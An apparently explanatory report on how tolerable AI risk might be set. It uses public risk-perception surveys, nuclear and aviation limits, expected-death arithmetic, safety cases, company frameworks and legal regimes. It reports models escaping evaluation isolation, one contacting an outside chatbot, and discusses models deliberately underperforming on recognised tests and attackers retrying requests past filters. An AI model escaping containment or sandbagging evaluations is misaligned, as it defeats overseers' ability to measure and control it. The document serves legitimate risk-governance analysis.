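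*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. In both studies, the nine characteristics largely reduced to two dimensions, dread and unknown risk. Dread covered risks that are likely to be fatal, can kill many people at once and frighten people at a gut level. Unknown risk covered dangers that are new, delayed and poorly understood. In 1978, involuntary risks belonged mainly with the unknown ones. By 2013, dread mattered more and was more closely tied to risks that people neither choose nor control.

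Neither study included AI, but we can reasonably guess where it would fall. The table compares two AI risks with nuclear power's 2013 ratings, which used seven-point scales.

| Characteristic | Nuclear power | A chatbot's mistakes, for its user | An epidemic started with a model's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Largely involuntary: 5.1, against an average of 2.9 for all 30 items | Voluntary, unless an employer requires its use | Involuntary for almost every victim |
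| Dread | High: 5.3, against an average of 2.8 | Low | High |
| Novelty | Fairly new: 3.7, against an average of 5.3 (1 is newest) | New, but quickly becoming familiar | New |

People will probably tolerate much less risk of an epidemic than of bad advice, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. A regulator has good reason to consider whether people chose the risk, since the victims of an epidemic did not. Novelty also deserves some weight, because people have had less time to discover what can go wrong. Dread is a more doubtful guide, because it is partly a response to the number of possible deaths, and a regulator that has already counted those deaths could count them twice.

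Answers about acceptability changed much more between 1978 and 2013 than the rankings of risk did. Participants wanted greater safety in half of their judgements in 1978, but in only about a quarter in 2013. The 1978 participants also accepted somewhat more risk from activities they considered more beneficial, but the 2013 participants did not.

Some of the 2013 answers are also hard to interpret as judgments about safety. Participants rated handguns the riskiest of the 30 items but on average wanted them made almost no safer, while they wanted cars made five to eight times safer. The questionnaire described an unacceptable risk as one that called for serious action, such as legislation, so people who opposed gun control had a reason to call the risk from handguns acceptable however many deaths they cause.

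### How safe self-driving cars have to be

Researchers have measured tolerance for AI risk most directly with self-driving cars. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, added 549 people in South Korea. Interviewers approached people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls, and randomly assigned them to consider either human-driven or self-driving cars. Participants then rated how acceptable they found yearly death rates ranging from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million.

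Fewer people accepted the higher rates, so the researchers could plot a curve showing the rate that any given share of people would accept. To be as widely accepted as human-driven cars, self-driving cars had to be about 5.5 times as safe in South Korea and 4.7 times as safe in China. The table shows the yearly risk of death that half the participants accepted.

| | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
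| Accepted from human-driven cars | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 480,000 |
| Accepted from self-driving cars | 1 in 450,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Actual risk on the roads | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 5,300 |

Even for human drivers, the risk participants said they would accept was far below the risk they already faced, about 90 times lower in China. People need to travel, so they use roads they consider too dangerous. Their answers may describe the safety they would like rather than the risk at which they would stop driving.

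Liu and colleagues then looked for the cause of the stricter standard. They asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, each exactly as safe as the average driver. On a ten-point scale of acceptability, the students rated the risk 5.4 for the human-driven ride and 4.7 for the self-driving one. They also feared the self-driving car more and trusted it less, but a statistical analysis linked only the lower trust to their lower acceptance of the risk. A study of 273 Korean students gave similar results. When another 120 Koreans read that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver, they found its risk about as acceptable as the human-driven taxi's.

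The explanation is plausible but unproven, because the students reported their trust and acceptance at the same time, and either could have influenced the other. The samples were also unrepresentative, and probably few participants clearly understood the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million.

*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) found equally strict demands for safety in three American studies with a total of 4,566 participants. In the first, a national survey, only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In the second, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. In both surveys, people who thought more highly of their own driving wanted self-driving cars to be safer.

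Shariff and colleagues suggested two reasons why people hold self-driving cars to a strict standard. One is overconfidence, since people who believe they drive far better than average will consider a slightly better-than-average car worse than themselves. The other is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs as well as a person. In their third study, they told half of 1,925 participants about the overconfidence effect. This group rated their own driving lower, at the 61st percentile instead of the 73rd, and demanded less of human drivers. But they still demanded about as much of self-driving cars, which suggests that overconfidence is not the main reason for the strict standard.

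A strict standard can lead to more deaths. A car that is four or five times as safe as a human driver would prevent 75% to 80% of road deaths. But Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND Corporation estimate that releasing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than people, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. The estimate depends on people being willing to ride in these cars, and most of the American respondents said they would not.

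*Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (Rafe and Das, 2026) used a nationally representative American survey from 2024 to examine whether bad human driving makes people more open to AI drivers. Worry about dangerous driving in their area made people slightly more favourable to AI drivers, but the worried were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which almost cancelled out the effect. The survey had no question about how safe an AI driver would have to be, so the earlier figures remain the best available.

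A standard of "four or five times as safe" requires a baseline. A medical chatbot could be compared with a nurse, but no human job provides a baseline for a model that might help start an epidemic. Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject average human performance as a yardstick for any safety-critical AI, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. The alternative is an absolute limit on risk, which other dangerous industries use.

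### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

These industries distinguish two kinds of risk. Individual risk is the chance that a particular person will die from an activity in a given year. Societal risk is the chance of a single event that kills many people. Suppose two factories each have 10,000 neighbours. The first kills one neighbour every year, while the second has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill all of its neighbours. The individual risk is the same at both factories, but the societal risk is much greater at the second.

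For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit on individual risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses the same figure for members of the public. The agency developed its system for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended it to other industries. The table shows the agency's main limits and one from aviation.

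| What the limit covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| A worker's risk of death from the job | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| A member of the public's risk of death from an industrial activity | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Risk low enough to be broadly acceptable | 1 in 1 million a year |
| An accident at one industrial site that kills 50 people or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Any one type of failure that would cause a catastrophic airliner crash | About 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |

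The aviation limit looks far stricter than the others, mostly because it covers one type of failure for one hour. If an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind, their combined risk is 1 in 10 million per hour. Someone who flies ten hours a year then has a yearly risk of about 1 in a million, the level the British regulator considers broadly acceptable.

A risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). British courts have interpreted this duty strictly since a 1949 case about a death in a coal mine. An operator has to take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it requires would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A power station with a risk of 1 in 50,000 could therefore break the law by refusing to fit a cheap valve that would halve that risk.

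### From a forecast to a yearly risk

Khlaaf and West point out that governments have not agreed on any such limit for AI. We can still convert expert forecasts into a yearly individual risk and compare that with the nuclear limit. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 10% chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid, and 2% if it is slow.

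There are about 74 years left until 2100. If the risk is the same every year, a total chance of P corresponds to a yearly chance of

1 − (1 − P)^(1/74).

If P is 10%, the annual probability of catastrophe is about 1.4 in 1,000. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would give any one person a one in ten chance of dying, so the individual risk is about 1.4 in 10,000 a year, which is 1.4 times the nuclear limit for the public. The table repeats the calculation for the 2% forecast, and for the 6% that follows if the two scenarios are equally likely.

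| Chance by 2100 | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Individual risk if a tenth of humanity dies | Individual risk if everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 700 | 1 in 7,000 | 1 in 700 |
| 6% | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 2% | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 37,000 | 1 in 3,700 |

Under the forecast's definition, a catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity, so the third column shows the lowest possible figures. At that death toll, a 2% chance of catastrophe gives an individual risk of about a quarter of the nuclear limit. This is still 27 times the broadly acceptable level, so a nuclear regulator would ask whether anyone could reasonably reduce it further. If the catastrophe killed everyone, even the 2% forecast would give a risk nearly three times the limit.

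The nuclear limit corresponds to about a 7% chance by 2100 of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, or about a 0.7% chance of one that kills everyone. To be broadly acceptable, either chance would have to be about a hundred times lower.

Spreading the risk evenly over time understates it in the years before 2050. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert expected half of the 10% risk to come before then. The individual risk would therefore be about 2.1 in 10,000 a year until 2050, which is about twice the limit, and about half that afterwards.

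The calculation doesn't work for every forecast. The median estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers came from a question that gave no date and covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so nobody can tell what share of people the event would kill. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the mean of the 1,321 answers to that question was 16.2%, so using the mean instead of the median could put the result above a limit.

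### Whether a nuclear limit suits AI

Among industries with established risk limits, nuclear power is probably the most similar to AI, because people see the accidents of both as involuntary, dreadful and capable of killing many at once. But nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident partly from the measured failure rates of pumps and valves. The estimate still involves judgement, especially for the worst accidents, but years of operation can show whether the individual figures behind it are right. There are no equivalent records for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe.

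Experts' estimates of AI risk vary too widely to show whether AI meets an engineering safety limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from Roman Yampolskiy. If we treat both as chances of extinction by 2100, each person's annual risk of death is either below 1 in 700,000, close to the broadly acceptable level, or about 1 in 11, nearly 900 times the tolerable limit. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues warn that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues add in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that the technology is changing too quickly for a stable scientific consensus to form.

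Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety to allow for this uncertainty. A regulator might require the estimated risk to be at most a tenth of the limit. But no margin could satisfy both LeCun and Yampolskiy, and a rule that had to satisfy the most pessimistic expert would forbid every release. The limit is more useful for a single danger that developers can test. In the virus case, a trial with novices could at least show whether one step toward an epidemic is realistic.

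Supporters of AI can object that its benefits might be far larger than those of a power station. Britain's limit for the public mostly rules out this argument, since the regulator treats a higher risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in extraordinary circumstances. A cure for ageing might well count as extraordinary, and the break-even risk is much higher for a system that could find such a cure than for one that only speeds up office work. But large benefits justify a risk only if people can't get them more safely, for instance by waiting a few years.

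The duty to reduce risk may therefore be more useful for AI than the limit. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought that affordable precautions could cut the largest AI risks by nearly half. If precautions halved the risk in the 2% forecast, they would prevent about 110,000 expected deaths a year in a population of eight billion. At £2 million per death prevented, roughly the value British officials use for road safety, that reduction is worth about £220 billion a year. Under the British test, developers and governments would have to take these precautions even if they cost more than that before the remaining risk counted as tolerable. This applies even though the 2% forecast is below the limit. If the true risk were several times smaller, the same reasoning would apply with a proportionately smaller sum. The cost of a precaution would have to include any lives lost because it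 delayed a useful system.

A limit on individual risk, like Charles Jones's growth model, treats a 1 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of one person in 10,000. But society would survive the second outcome, and later generations would still be born.

Limits on societal risk are meant to deal with such differences, but existing limits don't cover disasters this large. Even the 2% forecast implies a 1 in 3,700 chance of catastrophe each year, which is higher than the chance Britain tolerates of an accident that kills 50 people at a single site. If the limit became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, an event that killed 800 million people could have a yearly chance of no more than about 1 in 80 billion. No developer could demonstrate a risk that low, and no regulator designed the rule for disasters of that size. A societal limit for AI would require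 a new decision about how much worse extinction is than the deaths it involves.

The comparison is unfair to individual developers in one respect, because the forecasts cover all AI worldwide while the British limits apply to particular activities and sites. A company whose model adds almost nothing to the total risk could meet the limit even if AI as a whole does not. But if ten developers each reached the limit, the public would face ten times the intended risk. Dividing one limit equally among them would allow each a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year.

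### No direct survey of acceptable AI risk

The most direct way to set a limit would be to ask people what probability of an AI catastrophe they would accept, but there appears to be no sound survey that does so. One of the nearest, *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026), surveyed 8,551 American adults, 11 a day, between April 2024 and May 2026. It asked whether they supported further development of AI and how willing they were, from 0 to 10, to take risks in general. Each extra point of willingness was associated with about 0.2 points more support on a seven-point scale, so the respondents most willing to take risks were about two points more supportive than the least willing. Attitudes to risk evidently matter, but these answers don't show what probability of catastrophe people would accept.

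The answers about self-driving cars can serve as a rough substitute. Half the South Korean participants accepted a 1 in 450,000 yearly chance of death from self-driving cars. If they would accept the same chance of dying in an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, they would tolerate at most about a 0.16% chance of that catastrophe by 2100. For the Chinese participants, the limit is about 0.04%. Both are well below the experts' 2%.

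But South Koreans were living with a road risk of 1 in 12,000 a year. If we take that as the risk they tolerate, the same calculation gives a limit of about 6%, nearly 40 times higher. The limit therefore depends more on whether we use the risk people say they accept or the risk they live with than on which of the experts' two forecasts we use. A useful survey would have to ask separately what level of risk people would be comfortable with and at what level they would want the government to stop a release, even if that meant losing the benefits.

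## How a tolerable level of risk becomes a release decision

To decide whether to release a model, a developer has to compare the model's estimated risk with a limit, which may come from surveys or from other industries. Suppose a government decides that no new model may add more than 100 expected deaths a year. (Expected deaths are an average, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people counts as 100.) The developer of the virus model would then have to estimate how many deaths its model would add and how far its safeguards would reduce that number.

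### From a limit to a decision

The limit should be written down before anyone tests the model and should include both a severity and a probability. The developer then works out how harm could occur. Ziosi and colleagues point out that for general-purpose AI, this means considering the misuses the developer can foresee as well as the uses it intends, and methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

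Breaking each route to harm into steps helps in estimating its risk. Someone who wanted to start an outbreak would have to get useful answers, succeed in a laboratory and then spread the virus. If a plan has four steps and each succeeds one time in five, the plan succeeds about once in 600 attempts. A model that helps with only one step can make the plan at most five times as likely to succeed.

Nobody can measure the chance of an epidemic directly, so the developer has to measure a proxy, such as the share of novices who complete a laboratory task with the model's help. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if the company doesn't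 plan to release it. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this means that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) recommends pairing each threshold with a measurable target for the safeguards. For example, if the model doubles novices' success, the safeguards might have to stop at least 95% of would-be attackers. Raman and colleagues caution that a model's ability is an imperfect proxy for risk. The same model is more dangerous if more people want to misuse it, or if they can download it and remove its filters.

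Then the developer tests the model. The shared commitments in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include scheduling tests, which may take place during training as well as before and after release, and aiming not to underestimate what the model can do. The developer needs to test the model without safeguards to measure its abilities, and again with them to measure what an attacker could still get from it. The developer should then compare the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, with the limit.

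If the residual risk is above the limit, the developer can add safeguards, admit fewer users or hold the model back. In September 2026, OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. If the risk is below the limit, the developer can release the model but has to keep checking whether its estimates were right. It should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the model, such as a widely shared method of getting past the filters, because customers will soon depend on the model and object to losing it.

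### A worked example with invented numbers

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, estimate the expected harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. Suppose ten groups a year try to start an epidemic, and each success kills 100,000 people. Without the virus model, each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. With the model, the chance is 0.3%. The expected deaths per year are then

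without the model: 10 × 0.1% × 100,000 = 1,000

with the model: 10 × 0.3% × 100,000 = 3,000.

Without safeguards, the model would add 2,000 expected deaths a year. To meet the limit of 100, the safeguards have to prevent 1,900 of them, or 95%.

A filter that blocks 95% of dangerous requests would not achieve this. If an attacker tries 50 versions of a request, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. The developer therefore has to measure how many determined attackers its safeguards stop, which is harder than counting blocked requests.

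Suppose the developer believes that its safeguards remove 96% of the added risk. The residual risk is then 80 expected deaths a year, so the developer may release the model. The table shows what happens if one of the developer's figures is wrong by a factor of ten.

| The true situation | Added deaths per year without safeguards | With safeguards | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every estimate is right | 2,000 | 80 | Release |
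| There are 100 attempts a year, not 10 | 20,000 | 800 | Hold back |
| The model adds 2 percentage points to the chance of success, not 0.2 | 20,000 | 800 | Hold back |
| A success kills a million people, not 100,000 | 20,000 | 800 | Hold back |
| The safeguards miss 40% of the added risk, not 4% | 2,000 | 800 | Hold back |

Overestimating the risk can block an acceptable release. If the safeguards remove only 80% of the added risk, the developer estimates 400 deaths and must hold the model back. But if there is only one attempt a year, the true figure is 40, and customers go without a useful model that could have been released.

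If the estimates of attempts, added chance of success and deaths could each be ten times too high or too low, the model might add anything from 2 to 2 million deaths a year before safeguards. The three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction, but the developer still can't present 2,000 as a finding. One remedy is a margin of safety. If the developer aims for 10 deaths a year instead of 100, a tenfold error in any one estimate won't take it over the limit. The safeguards would then have to remove 99.5% of the added risk, and filters that strict would probably refuse many legitimate questions from biologists.

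The result also depends on what kind of limit the government chose. The 2,000 expected deaths, spread over eight billion people, amount to an individual risk of 1 in 4 million a year, which is below the level that Britain's safety regulator considers broadly acceptable. A limit on individual risk alone would therefore let the developer release this model with no safeguards. But the model adds a 2% chance each year of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Even if safeguards remove 95% of that risk, the remaining chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, five times what Britain tolerates for an accident that kills 50 people at one site. The safeguards would have to remove 99% of the risk to meet that limit.

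### What a safety case contains

The developer has to present this reasoning so that others can check it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the virus model, the main claim might be that selling access through the company's own servers will add fewer than 100 expected deaths a year. The argument might be that the filters stop most attackers and that staff would notice the rest in time. The evidence would include the trial with novices and the results of paying people to attack the filters. The developer should also list the assumptions, for instance that there are about ten attempts a year and nobody steals the weights, and state which new findings would invalidate the case.

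Stelling and colleagues describe three types of argument that developers use in AI safety cases: that the model lacks the dangerous ability (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has the ability (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful (alignment). If the novices in the trial succeed, the developer can no longer argue inability and has to rely on control. Showing that the model has no harmful aims of its own wouldn't be enough, because in this case the harmful aims come from the user.

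Nuclear engineers have a well-developed method for supporting such arguments. In the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, they broke a possible accident down into smaller failures, gave each one a probability and combined the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works when engineers can specify in advance how a system might fail. Developers can't do that for a general-purpose model, and the paper reports no consensus on the best available method for AI.

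OpenAI accepts that it has not reached the nuclear standard. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of their most advanced reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) before continuing them. The paper called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors would be hard.

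A safety case also needs a reviewer who is willing to reject it. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. These reviewers know the model well, but the managers who decide also have to think about revenue.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. Access matters because a reviewer who sees only the finished safety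 case can check its logic but can't tell whether the company left out a worrying result.

### What companies have written down

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which explain how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%. The table compares the frameworks with the procedure above.

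| Step | What Stelling and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| State a tolerance | No company combined a severity with a probability |
| Model how harm could occur | Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios |
| Set capability thresholds | Eight companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds |
| Set targets for safeguards | No company gave a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse |
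| Estimate residual risk | No company showed that its thresholds would keep the risk below its tolerance |
| Stop if safeguards fall short | Four companies scored 50%, and the other eight 25% or less |
| Watch for new risks after release | Nine companies scored 10% or less |

The companies all scored below 25% on setting a risk tolerance, and they scored almost nothing for seeking outside advice or public input on it. xAI named one of the clearest levels of harm from misuse, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's level for severe harm was higher, at thousands of people killed or seriously hurt, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. But neither company specified how likely such harm would have to be before it held a model back, so an outsider can't tell whether either would accept a chance of one in ten or one in a billion.

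Most capability thresholds were qualitative and used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that the companies did not define. In the worked example, raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.11% would reach the limit of 100 deaths a year. Many people wouldn't call that increase meaningful, so a company could honestly decide that its model had not crossed the threshold.

Low scores don't prove that the companies behave recklessly. Stelling and colleagues judged only the frameworks, and a company may do more or less in practice than it has promised. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had committed to. Some vagueness is reasonable while the science is immature. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The scores are a year old, and Anthropic has since replaced its policy, in February 2026. However, the finding about tolerance doesn't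 depend on fine scoring judgements, because anyone can check whether a document contains a probability.

### The same thresholds for every company

In a July 2026 proposal, Anterola and colleagues compared how three leading companies define a dangerous level of ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's High threshold is based on what a model can do, such as automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's is based on the resulting harm, and a model reaches it by helping with major attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic had left its cyber threshold undecided and dropped the category in February, though it still tests for these abilities. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

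They propose a common minimum standard that outsiders could check, with companies free to be stricter. For misuse, the standard would be a level of expected harm, calculated with the formula from the worked example. They then multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the company's servers and lower for access limited to vetted users. It can be higher than 1 for published weights because users can remove the safeguards.

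The method works better for some risks than for others. Anterola and colleagues produced estimates for cybersecurity, but they had to assume most of the inputs. Even the best-documented input, the present cost of cybercrime, ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to support any number. For models that automate AI research, they gave up on estimating harm and proposed a threshold based on whether a model speeds up AI progress beyond its previous trend.

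A common formula would at least show where two companies disagree. If one expects ten attacks a year and another expects a thousand, an auditor can ask both for their evidence. But people may trust a precise threshold too much when it is based on guesses. Anterola and colleagues say their calculation should inform thresholds, not determine release decisions.

### Reviews before staff use and before release

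Models can also cause harm before release. In the July attack on Hugging Face, models under evaluation escaped the controls meant to isolate them, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. A single review just before release is too late to prevent such harm.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring it. It considers alignment too unreliable at this stage to prevent harm by itself.

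The second stage begins when employees start using the model for real work. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, which OpenAI regards as a major change in risk. Isolation no longer offers much protection, so the company relies more on the model's own behaviour, on filters and on monitoring. Before public release it runs further tests, including tests by outsiders for its most capable models.

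These reviews cover what a rule about release alone would miss. But reviewers also need a limit to compare the evidence with. Without one, they can ask for better evidence but have no agreed way to decide when it is good enough.

A withdrawal plan needs a deadline as well as a trigger, as an incident in September shows. An OpenAI model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. 日本時事新聞 reports that a central system can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

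### When rivals raise the baseline

The worked example counts only the deaths that the model adds, so the result depends on the baseline. Suppose a rival has already released an equally capable, unprotected model that raises the chance of a successful attack to 0.3%. The developer's model would then add no expected deaths, even without filters. It would meet the limit of 100 deaths, although the world would face 3,000 expected deaths a year, up from 1,000.

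Some companies have reserved the right to reason this way. Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent ones, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The Decoder reported that OpenAI may also adjust its requirements in that situation, as long as overall risk doesn't increase.

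A good argument for measuring marginal risk is that the developer's filters protect nobody and only annoy honest users as long as attackers can use the rival's model. But the rival might add filters later, or a court might order it to withdraw its model. If the developer has dropped its own filters by then, the risk stays at 3,000 deaths, and each company can cite the other as its reason for doing nothing.

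The baseline can also rise even if no rival is reckless, since ten releases that each just meet the limit would together double the original 1,000 expected deaths. Fixing the baseline at a particular date would prevent this but would hold a developer responsible for risk it can't reduce. A regulator could ask for both comparisons. The current baseline shows what holding back this model would achieve, while the fixed one shows how far the total has risen and whether the whole industry needs stricter rules.

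### What the tests can miss

A model that recognises a test may perform worse than it can. If the model in the worked example did this, testers might measure a 0.12% chance of success instead of the true 0.3%. They would then estimate 200 added deaths a year and conclude that safeguards need to prevent only half of them. With safeguards that halve the added deaths, the true residual risk would be 1,000 deaths a year, ten times the limit.

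OpenAI tries to reduce this problem by replaying records of real programming work and watching how a new model behaves. These replays should be harder for the model to recognise than an artificial test. OpenAI also checks how easily it can monitor a model, since a model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to catch than one that doesn't. These methods help assess a model's general behaviour, but they are less useful for finding out how much it would help someone grow a virus, because such requests rarely appear in ordinary office work.

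Even when a model performs as well as it can, evidence about its effect on people is scarce. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the kind of trial that the developer of the virus model needs. In it, 153 novices attempted a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory, randomly assigned to use either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

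The result is reassuring about those models, but it can't show that their effect was small, because only about four people in one group and five in the other completed the core tasks. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from cutting the success rate to about one-fifth of its original level to almost tripling it. In the worked example, a doubling would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, so a developer could not use this trial to show that its risk was below 100 expected deaths a year.

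Small effects can also multiply across the steps of an attack. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If an attack required five such steps and the model had the same effect on each, an effect of 1.4 would make the whole attack more than five times as likely to succeed, while an effect of 0.74, which is also consistent with the trial, would cut its chances by more than three-quarters.

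The larger problem is that the models in the trial were already out of date when the results appeared in February 2026, and developers have released much more capable ones since. Repeating the trial for every major model would take months each time, because a company would have to recruit and train hundreds of novices. A practical compromise would be to run quicker tests on each new model and repeat the laboratory trial when those tests show a large jump in ability.

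### One gate or several

A developer can also release the model in stages, first to a few users and then to more, with a decision at each stage. Suppose it thinks its filters are equally likely to remove 98% or only 80% of the added risk. The residual risk is then either 40 or 400 expected deaths a year, with an average of 220. If the developer made only one release decision, with a limit of 100, it would have to hold the model back.

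Suppose the developer first runs a three-month pilot on its own servers, with 5% of the exposure of a full release. The pilot adds about three expected deaths (220 × 5% × a quarter of a year). If the pilot shows how good the filters are, the developer can release the model widely when the residual risk is 40 expected deaths a year and withdraw it when the risk is 400. The public then has an even chance of getting a useful model that the single gate would have blocked.

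Staging also helps when the model would pass a single gate. If the developer is 90% sure that the filters are the good ones, the average residual risk is 76 deaths and the model passes. There is still a one in ten chance that the true figure is 400. If it is, the developer could find out in a pilot before everyone has access.

Epidemics are too rare for a pilot to measure their risk directly. In the worked example, attackers would succeed only about once in 33 years even without safeguards, so three months without a successful attack would be almost no evidence of safety. A pilot has to measure something more common, such as how often the filters miss dangerous requests. If staff find 300 dangerous requests and the filters missed 15 of them, the filters miss about 5%, and the true rate is probably between 3% and 8%. Staff have to search for these requests independently, because a count based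 on what the filters flagged would leave out the ones they missed.

Admitting one customer in twenty to a pilot won't reduce exposure to 5% of what it would be in a full release if attackers are more eager than other people to get in. Vetting users makes a pilot safer, and OpenAI does this in its Daybreak programme for cyber defence and its Rosalind programme for the life sciences. But vetted scientists rarely try to misuse a model, so the developer learns less about how the public would behave. It can partly make up for this by paying people to attack the safeguards at every stage.

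A single go/no-go decision is still necessary before a developer publishes a model's weights. Publication increases exposure all at once and permanently, however many pilots the developer has run, so the evidence has to be good enough for the whole risk.

Staged release can also turn into full release without anyone deciding on it. Each new group of customers seems like a small addition, and the existing ones complain if the company stops. To prevent this, the developer should specify before the pilot which results would justify the next stage, and keep access where it is if the results are unclear. For the virus model, the requirements might be a test with at least 300 dangerous requests, a miss rate below 2% and an outside reviewer who has seen the raw records.

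## Who sets the standard, and what the law requires

A developer that sets such conditions for itself can drop them when a rival launches first, unless they are legally binding. Governments can make companies take precautions in several ways, which differ in who must produce evidence of safety and when.

### Six legal forms of precaution

| Legal form | What the developer must do before release | Who bears the burden of proof |
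|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Stay out: nobody may build or release the system | Anyone who wants to lift the ban |
| Approval before sale | Convince a regulator that this model is safe enough | The developer, for each model |
| Licensing | Convince a regulator that the company is fit to do this work | The developer, for its own competence |
| Mandatory insurance | Find an insurer willing to cover the damage | The developer, when it deals with the insurer |
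| Duty to assess and publish | Test the model and publish the results | Anyone who wants to stop the release |
| Liability after harm | Nothing | The victims, once the harm has happened |

Most countries require approval for medicines. For the virus model, a regulator would read the safety case and could refuse approval until the developer had run the trial with novices. A licence applies to the company, so it can cover training and internal use as well as release. The regulator can also suspend the licence, which gives the company a reason to be careful with every model.

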